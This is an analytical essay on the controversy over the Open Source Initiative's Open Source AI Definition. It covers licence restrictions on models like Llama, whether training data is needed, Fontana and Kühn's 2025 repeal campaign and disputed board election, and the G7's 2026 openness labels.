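Llama 3 is the easy case, because its licence terms are enough to reject its claim to be open source, whatever one thinks about training data. One FOSDEM panellist therefore saw no reason to rush out a new definition to deal with it. Slides from the Open Source Initiative's *2025 affiliates town hall* (2025) single out two sets of terms: an acceptable use policy that prohibits certain uses, and additional commercial terms that deny the largest companies an automatic licence. MoFo's *SXSW Retrospective* describes a panel at which a speaker explained that Meta uses such policies and custom licences to address the risk that people will misuse general-purpose models. Preventing misuse may be a good reason for a use policy, but it hardly explains a limit based on a company's number of users. FLOSShub's *FLOSS Research* (2024)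 records that Maffulli thought similar terms for Llama 2 were meant to favour a single economic actor. Fontana also criticised licences that discriminate in this way while claiming to be open.

The Apache-licensed model is a harder case. Its users can run it for any purpose, fine-tune it, sell it and share their changes, but they cannot retrain it from scratch or search its training data.

*What should open source AI mean?* (Brooks, Craven and colleagues, 2025), a collection of short statements, shows that Red Hat's own staff disagreed about how much this matters. Erik Erlandson wrote that open weights fall short on transparency and reproducibility, because anyone can build an open source program from its code but few makers publish what it would take to rebuild a model. Jason Brooks answered the demand for base ingredients by arguing that anyone with a laptop can modify and compile the Linux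 kernel, while only a very large organisation could retrain a typical language model. He added that people can audit a model by running it. But running a model shows only how it responds to the inputs someone thought to try, so Brooks's audit could easily miss a hidden behaviour that a rare phrase sets off.

Walter Scheirer, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, suggested in the same collection that the answer depends on the user. A campaign group that wants a customised assistant may need only the weights, while researchers who study how a model works need the data too. Scheirer was willing to call both kinds of release open source "in some sense". His examples support giving them separate names at least as well, since a researcher who saw the Apache-licensed model labelled "open source" would not learn from the label that the data was missing.

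Fontana asked the FOSDEM panel whether two terms or two levels of openness might resolve the dispute. One panellist saw some use in several categories but warned that people want a yes or no answer. The panellist also compared open weights without data to freeware, software that costs nothing but comes without source code. "Open weights" is an accurate name for the Apache-licensed model. The freeware comparison understates what users may do with it, because freeware licences commonly forbid modification and resale, which the Apache licence allows.

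The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, also proposed the name "open weights" for systems that meet the OSAID but withhold some of their data. The OSAID requires those systems to come with their training code and a full description of the data. Calling them "open weights" would hide how much more than the weights their makers had released, so they would need a third name.

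## The case for repealing the definition

By early 2025 Fontana wanted the OSI to withdraw the definition. He and Kühn ran for the OSI's board that spring on a joint programme, the Shared Platform for OSI Reform. Paying individual members voted on Fontana's seat and affiliated organisations on Kühn's, so the two did not compete. In *Repeated Mistakes Lead to Unfair OSI Elections*, Kühn (2025) called them an opposition ticket.

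### What the platform asked for

Repeal was the first of the platform's four planks. Fontana and Kühn argued that the OSI had acted too quickly, imposed "an overly ambitious policy compromise" and split the community. They would have settled for turning the OSAID into preliminary, non-binding recommendations, as Kühn had suggested in 2024. Either way, they wanted a long period of study and discussion, "perhaps as long as 5 or 10 years", before the OSI adopted a formal definition. Fontana posted this plank in pchestek's *What do you think of the Open Source AI Definition?*, a forum thread for the candidates, and said the issue was what had made him run.

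Repeal suited both candidates even if they disagreed about training data. Kühn considered freely licensed public training sets the ideal, while Fontana had doubted that a definition should require the data. People can support repeal whether they think the OSAID requires too little or too much, without settling that argument. But the platform therefore left open what the OSI should adopt after its years of study, and the two candidates might have disagreed about that by then.

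### Whether the OSI acted too soon

In *A Vision for OSI's Future*, two other candidates, Carlo Piana and McCoy Smith (2025), rejected the charge of haste. Piana, a former chair of the OSI board, argued that opportunists would have diluted the term while the OSI waited, and that the EU's AI Act made a clear definition urgent. Smith, a lawyer running for the same seat as Fontana, had watched Maffulli travel the world to collect comments on the first draft and didn't think anyone could call that rushed.

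Smith's reply is about how many people the OSI consulted, but Fontana wanted the OSI to wait until the technology had developed and a consensus had emerged from practice. Traveling to consult more people could not have sped that up. One defender of the OSAID in the candidates' thread unintentionally helped Fontana's case by noting that Netscape adopted the OSD immediately in 1998, whereas it is now very difficult to release an AI system that meets the OSAID.

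Piana's reply is stronger. The AI Act, which became law in summer 2024, contains exemptions for open source AI, and lawmakers had struggled to define what qualified, according to OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). Regulators would have to interpret the term whether or not the OSI was ready. But Fontana also thought the OSI should tell them that models under discriminatory licences are not open source. The Act's timetable doesn't explain why the OSI also had to settle the question of training data.

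### Whether the community supports it

Fontana claimed that the OSAID had no general support among open source developers and that those who paid attention to it "largely condemned it". A participant from Japan replied that, as far as they knew, only a few individuals in certain communities had openly opposed it. They said that they had presented the OSAID to Japanese developers, nearly all of whom understood its outline, that their blog post explaining it had drawn 10,000 page views, and that the Japanese government and companies such as Toyota knew of the definition. This is good evidence that people in Japan were aware of the OSAID, but little evidence that they approved of it.

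Another participant pointed out that at universities, some faculty members, several open source offices and a consortium of research libraries had endorsed the definition or issued statements of support. They warned that repeal might suggest to these people that their work on it had not been worthwhile. A researcher who had contributed to the OSI's process disagreed. In their experience, academics need data, and full information about it, much more than open licences, so a definition that lets makers withhold data is of limited use to them.

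The corporate and institutional endorsements are cautious. In OSI's *Endorser organizations*, Bloomberg supports the OSI's "initial efforts to begin establishing a clearer definition". In *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, OpenForum Europe calls the approach to data information sensible and expects its details to change. On the other side, Kühn reported that four affiliates had nominated him and that Debian supported the platform.

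This evidence does not show the general condemnation that Fontana claimed. It fits much better with his description, in the same post, of a community "(at best) divided" over what open source AI should mean. Division is still a serious problem for the OSI, because it has no legal power over the term "open source" and depends on people agreeing to follow its definitions.

### Whether companies have changed

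Fontana's third premise was that the OSAID had had "zero impact on the behavior or rhetoric" of companies that release models. The participant from Japan disagreed, saying that since the OSAID appeared, Japanese companies that release models under the MIT or Apache licences have rarely called the models open source and have just named the licence. This is one person's impression, but it describes the kind of change in rhetoric that Fontana said had not happened.

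Later evidence mostly favours Fontana. Toscano (2025), in *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, examined about 20,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Nearly 60% of those labelled "open" had no licence at all, and custom licences that restrict use were becoming more popular. The study has no figures from before the OSAID, so it cannot measure the definition's effect, but it shows how loosely developers still used "open" a year later. The OSI itself reported in August 2025 that IBM and DeepSeek were gradually releasing more of the training code and infrastructure for Granite and R1, and conceded that many people still said "Open Source AI" when they meant open weights. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original OSD, told FOSS Force that openwashing had been the problem before the definition and still was a year later.

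In mid-2026 the analyst firm RedMonk called adoption of the definition "minimal". RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* classifies 40 prominent downloadable models. Half have licences that restrict use, and the rest have open source licences, but their makers have not released everything that a stricter definition would require. Even IBM, Fontana's employer, had published detailed training documentation without the training code. RedMonk left out OLMo and Pythia, which come with data and code, because they were not competitive with the models it tracks.

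Fontana was nearly right about the large developers, but the same test counts against the alternative he preferred. Meta called Llama open source despite OSD 5 and 6, even though people had agreed on those criteria for 27 years. If companies ignoring a definition were enough to justify repealing it, the OSI would have to repeal the OSD too. The OSD differs because open source developers broadly agree when they object to a discriminatory licence, so Fontana's premise about impact depends heavily on his premise about support.

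### Whether the text is clear enough to revise

Fontana also called the OSAID "quite unclear or muddled" about what a model's maker must release from its training process. He doubted that the few models the OSI had named as possibly compliant met the requirements. The other participant in the exchange expected reviews of individual models to settle such doubts, as decades of public discussion had settled doubts about licences.

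Fontana's criticism seems overstated on training code, since version 1.0 plainly requires all the code used to train the system. His criticism is stronger on data, and some of the evidence for it comes from the OSI. The OSI's August 2025 report, like the FAQ, goes beyond the definition's text by requiring makers to release whatever training data they can distribute. In *Open Source Initiative Helps G7 Deliver Vision On AI Openness* (May 2026), the OSI described a new text by the G7 governments as limiting the exceptions more tightly than the OSAID does. That comparison makes sense only if the OSAID lets makers withhold data they could have shared.

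Most of the other candidates wanted to rewrite the OSAID to make it clearer. Smith proposed to defend it and mend it if necessary. Another candidate wanted a structured review to remove whatever made compliance hard to judge. Fontana answered that revision was "not a viable option". He said the OSAID was too complex, impractical and comprehensive, and that it tried to bridge "irreconcilable views" with a compromise that satisfied almost nobody.

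One candidate suggested a way to accommodate both views. The OSI could rename the current text the "Lesser OSAID", after the Lesser GPL, a weaker version of the GPL, and write a second version that required full access to the training data. A participant objected that this was unnecessary because the OSAID sets a minimum and makers can already offer more. They can, but two names would tell users which makers had done so. The proposal weakens Fontana's claim that revision could not work. It would not satisfy Kühn, because a system with undisclosed data would still carry a form of the open source name. It also would not make the lesser standard easier to meet.

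### Meta and models with open weights

The most common objection was that repeal would help Meta. In *What do you think of the Board Agreement?*, a forum user called ttx asked what repeal would achieve beyond leaving Meta freer to advertise "open source AI". Another participant asked Fontana how he would counter Meta's lobbying for its own definition in the EU. The OSI was making a similar argument to its affiliates, telling them in slides that there were only two visions of open source AI in Brussels, "Meta's, and the OSAID".

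Fontana answered that regulators could fall back on the OSD, since terms like Meta's, or a ban on use by people in the EU, already violate OSD 5 and 6. He called the Meta problem "relatively simple". He thought the OSI should have focused on this point, where nearly everyone agreed, and left alone what he considered the hardest policy question in free software.

A participant who had also criticised the OSAID over data then asked about models with openly licensed weights but secret training data and code, which the OSAID excludes. The participant argued that without the OSAID, people could call these models open source "with OSI approval". Repeal would therefore let makers call a model open source while keeping its training data secret, which many critics had condemned the OSAID for allowing, and would let them withhold the training code too.

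Fontana replied that companies already called such models open source, without regard to the OSI. He accepted that in theory the OSAID put the OSI in a stronger position to object, but he had not seen the OSI do so publicly. The OSI had, however, been condemning Meta since before the definition existed. He also pointed out that before the OSAID, the OSI had never said that an open source licence was all a model needed, so its silence after a repeal would not amount to approval.

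When pressed, Fontana said that "overall" he preferred a 2025 without the OSAID. The OSI could have taken longer and produced a definition that reflected mature practice and broad agreement. In the meantime, people might have had to tolerate some uses of the term "open source AI" that they would later regard as misuse. He thought this was a small drawback because the OSAID wasn't preventing those uses anyway.

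This position is coherent, but part of it is out of date. The OSI has since publicly objected to the use of "open source" for weights alone, in its August 2025 report and in a 2026 post titled "Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better." It could have made the same objection under OSD 2, but only by taking a view on what counts as a model's source code, a question Fontana wanted to postpone. It is much less clear whether the objections have changed what companies say. A ten-year wait also carries a risk he did not address in the thread. The longer people use "open source" for weights alone, the more likely that usage is to become the mature practice that the OSI is waiting to describe.

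### The March 2025 election

An hour after voting closed on 17 March, the OSI emailed the candidates and gave them 47 hours to sign its board agreement, according to Kühn's *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* (2025). Kühn says the organisers had told candidates at orientation that only those the board appointed would have to sign. One clause obliges directors to "support publicly all Board decisions", including those they opposed, and the reform platform had called this a gag order. Kühn says he and Fontana returned signed agreements before the deadline. Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election* adds that both had struck out the clause.

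The OSI excluded them, announcing that two candidates were ineligible because they "did not sign the current board agreement" and that a third had returned it late (OSI, 2025). Maffulli told Kühn that the document he and Fontana had signed was not the one the board had sent. Tracy Hinds, the OSI's chair, said the agreement had been the same for five years and that no candidate had run before while publicly refusing to sign it. Smith won the seat Fontana had sought, and Piana kept his.

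Both sides agree that Fontana and Kühn signed an edited copy of the agreement, but they disagree about whether it counts. The OSI had reason to say it didn't, since a party to an agreement can't usually rewrite the terms alone. Kühn's complaint about timing is more persuasive. In its review that April, the OSI concluded that it should check candidates' eligibility before voting begins. The votes are only advisory, so the board could have published the full count and then declined to appoint Fontana and Kühn. FOSS Force (2025) reported on a petition for the complete results, which the OSI was still withholding in July 2025, according to Kühn. Smith's victory is therefore weak evidence of how many voters favoured repeal.

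The disputed clause matters to the repeal campaign because a director bound by it could not easily have kept criticising the OSAID in public. Fontana, posting as rfontana (2025), later proposed a different reading in *We all know OSI elections are advisory-only*, arguing that a director can respectfully dissent in public and still support a decision as one the board has properly made. The OSI held no board election in spring 2026 and, according to LWN's *OSI pauses 2026 board election cycle*, set up a working group to review how it selects directors.

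### The Ghent talk

In February 2026 Fontana spoke at Configuration Management Camp, a conference in Ghent, about how companies exploit gaps in open source. He was on holiday and not speaking for IBM. He said that companies that make AI models use the word "open" extensively but "meaninglessly". He considered this worse than source-available licensing, in which users can at least read the code. Brockmeier paraphrased him as saying that these models fail the accepted definition because their makers publish no source code, "in this case training data", and often do not disclose information about the data.

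Fontana's emphasis had shifted since 2024, from how impractical it would be for developers to release their training data to what the public loses when they don't. Equating training data with source code sounds like a reversal of his earlier view, but those words are Brockmeier's and may be an explanation for readers. Fontana's quoted complaint is about "extreme non-transparency" in a field that keeps calling itself open source. He could consistently hold that secrecy about data is harmful and that a definition requiring the data is a poor remedy.

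Fontana did not think a new licence would help. He argued that licences are "very brittle tools" that worked for a limited purpose in the 1980s and 1990s. The GPL, for example, requires companies to provide source code when they distribute a program, but a company that runs a modified version as an online service doesn't distribute it. Fontana proposed adding new rights to the four freedoms, including rights to reproduce and to verify. The right to reproduce extends existing work on reproducible builds, which lets people check that a published program comes from its published source. The right to verify would let users test claims, such as a company's assurance that its service runs unmodified open source software.

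These rights would require more of a language model than the OSAID does. Nobody can reproduce a model from a description of private data, and users need some way to inspect the training set to verify that the model's maker excluded certain material. Brockmeier does not report that Fontana drew this conclusion, and Fontana said he was not trying to replace the existing freedoms or the notion of an open source licence.

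Asked about the OSAID afterwards, Fontana called it too complicated, impractical and "sort of pointless, frankly". He said it was meant to deal with undisclosed training data but has "kind of a hole in it", presumably meaning that makers may still withhold the data. Fixing one of these problems would probably worsen the other. If the OSI closed the hole by requiring the data, even fewer developers could comply, and if it made the definition more practical, the hole would probably grow. This conflict is perhaps the best support for his claim that revision cannot rescue the compromise, but it is also a problem for any successor. The 2025 platform had assumed that the OSI would eventually adopt a formal definition, but in Ghent he wondered whether a definition was the right approach at all, adding that he would "have to think about that more".

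### The definition since then

The OSI has not repealed the OSAID or turned it into recommendations, and version 1.0 was still the current text in late 2026. Maffulli left in October 2025. According to FOSS Force's *Duane O’Brien Takes OSI’s Hot Seat* (2026), his replacement inherited a community still worried about the definition. In its *2025 annual report*, the OSI promised to "advance" the OSAID in 2026. By then it had published a white paper on data governance with the research group Open Future, run an online conference on the subject and held a workshop in Berkeley. This is the kind of study the platform asked for, except that the definition remains in force while the study continues.

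The clearest sign of influence came in May 2026, when the digital ministers of the G7 countries approved a text that OSI staff had helped to draft. G7 (2026) sets out four labels:

| Label | Licence | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Released | Released in full |
| Open Source AI | Open source | Released | Released unless this is legally or technically impossible, with data information about the rest |
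| Open Weights AI | Open source | Not required | Not required |
| Weights Available AI | Restricts use | Not required | Not required |

The G7's description of data information follows the OSAID almost word for word, including the list of data that people can obtain for a fee. The platform's claim that the OSAID showed no sign of influencing regulators was therefore premature, although the G7 text is not binding and calls the meaning of open source AI "contested".

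The ministers also departed from the OSAID in ways that suit its critics. They explicitly required the release of shareable data, which the OSAID's text does not, and they gave systems with full data a separate name, much as the "Lesser OSAID" proposal would have done. They treated openness as a spectrum, whereas Maffulli had insisted in August 2025 that open source is a threshold a system either meets or does not. The label "Weights Available" covers models whose licences restrict use, the group Fontana had wanted the OSI to concentrate on. "Open Weights" covers the models whose mislabelling he had been willing to tolerate for a while. RedMonk expects "Open Weights" to become the usual term because no major competitive model qualifies for either label containing the words "open source".
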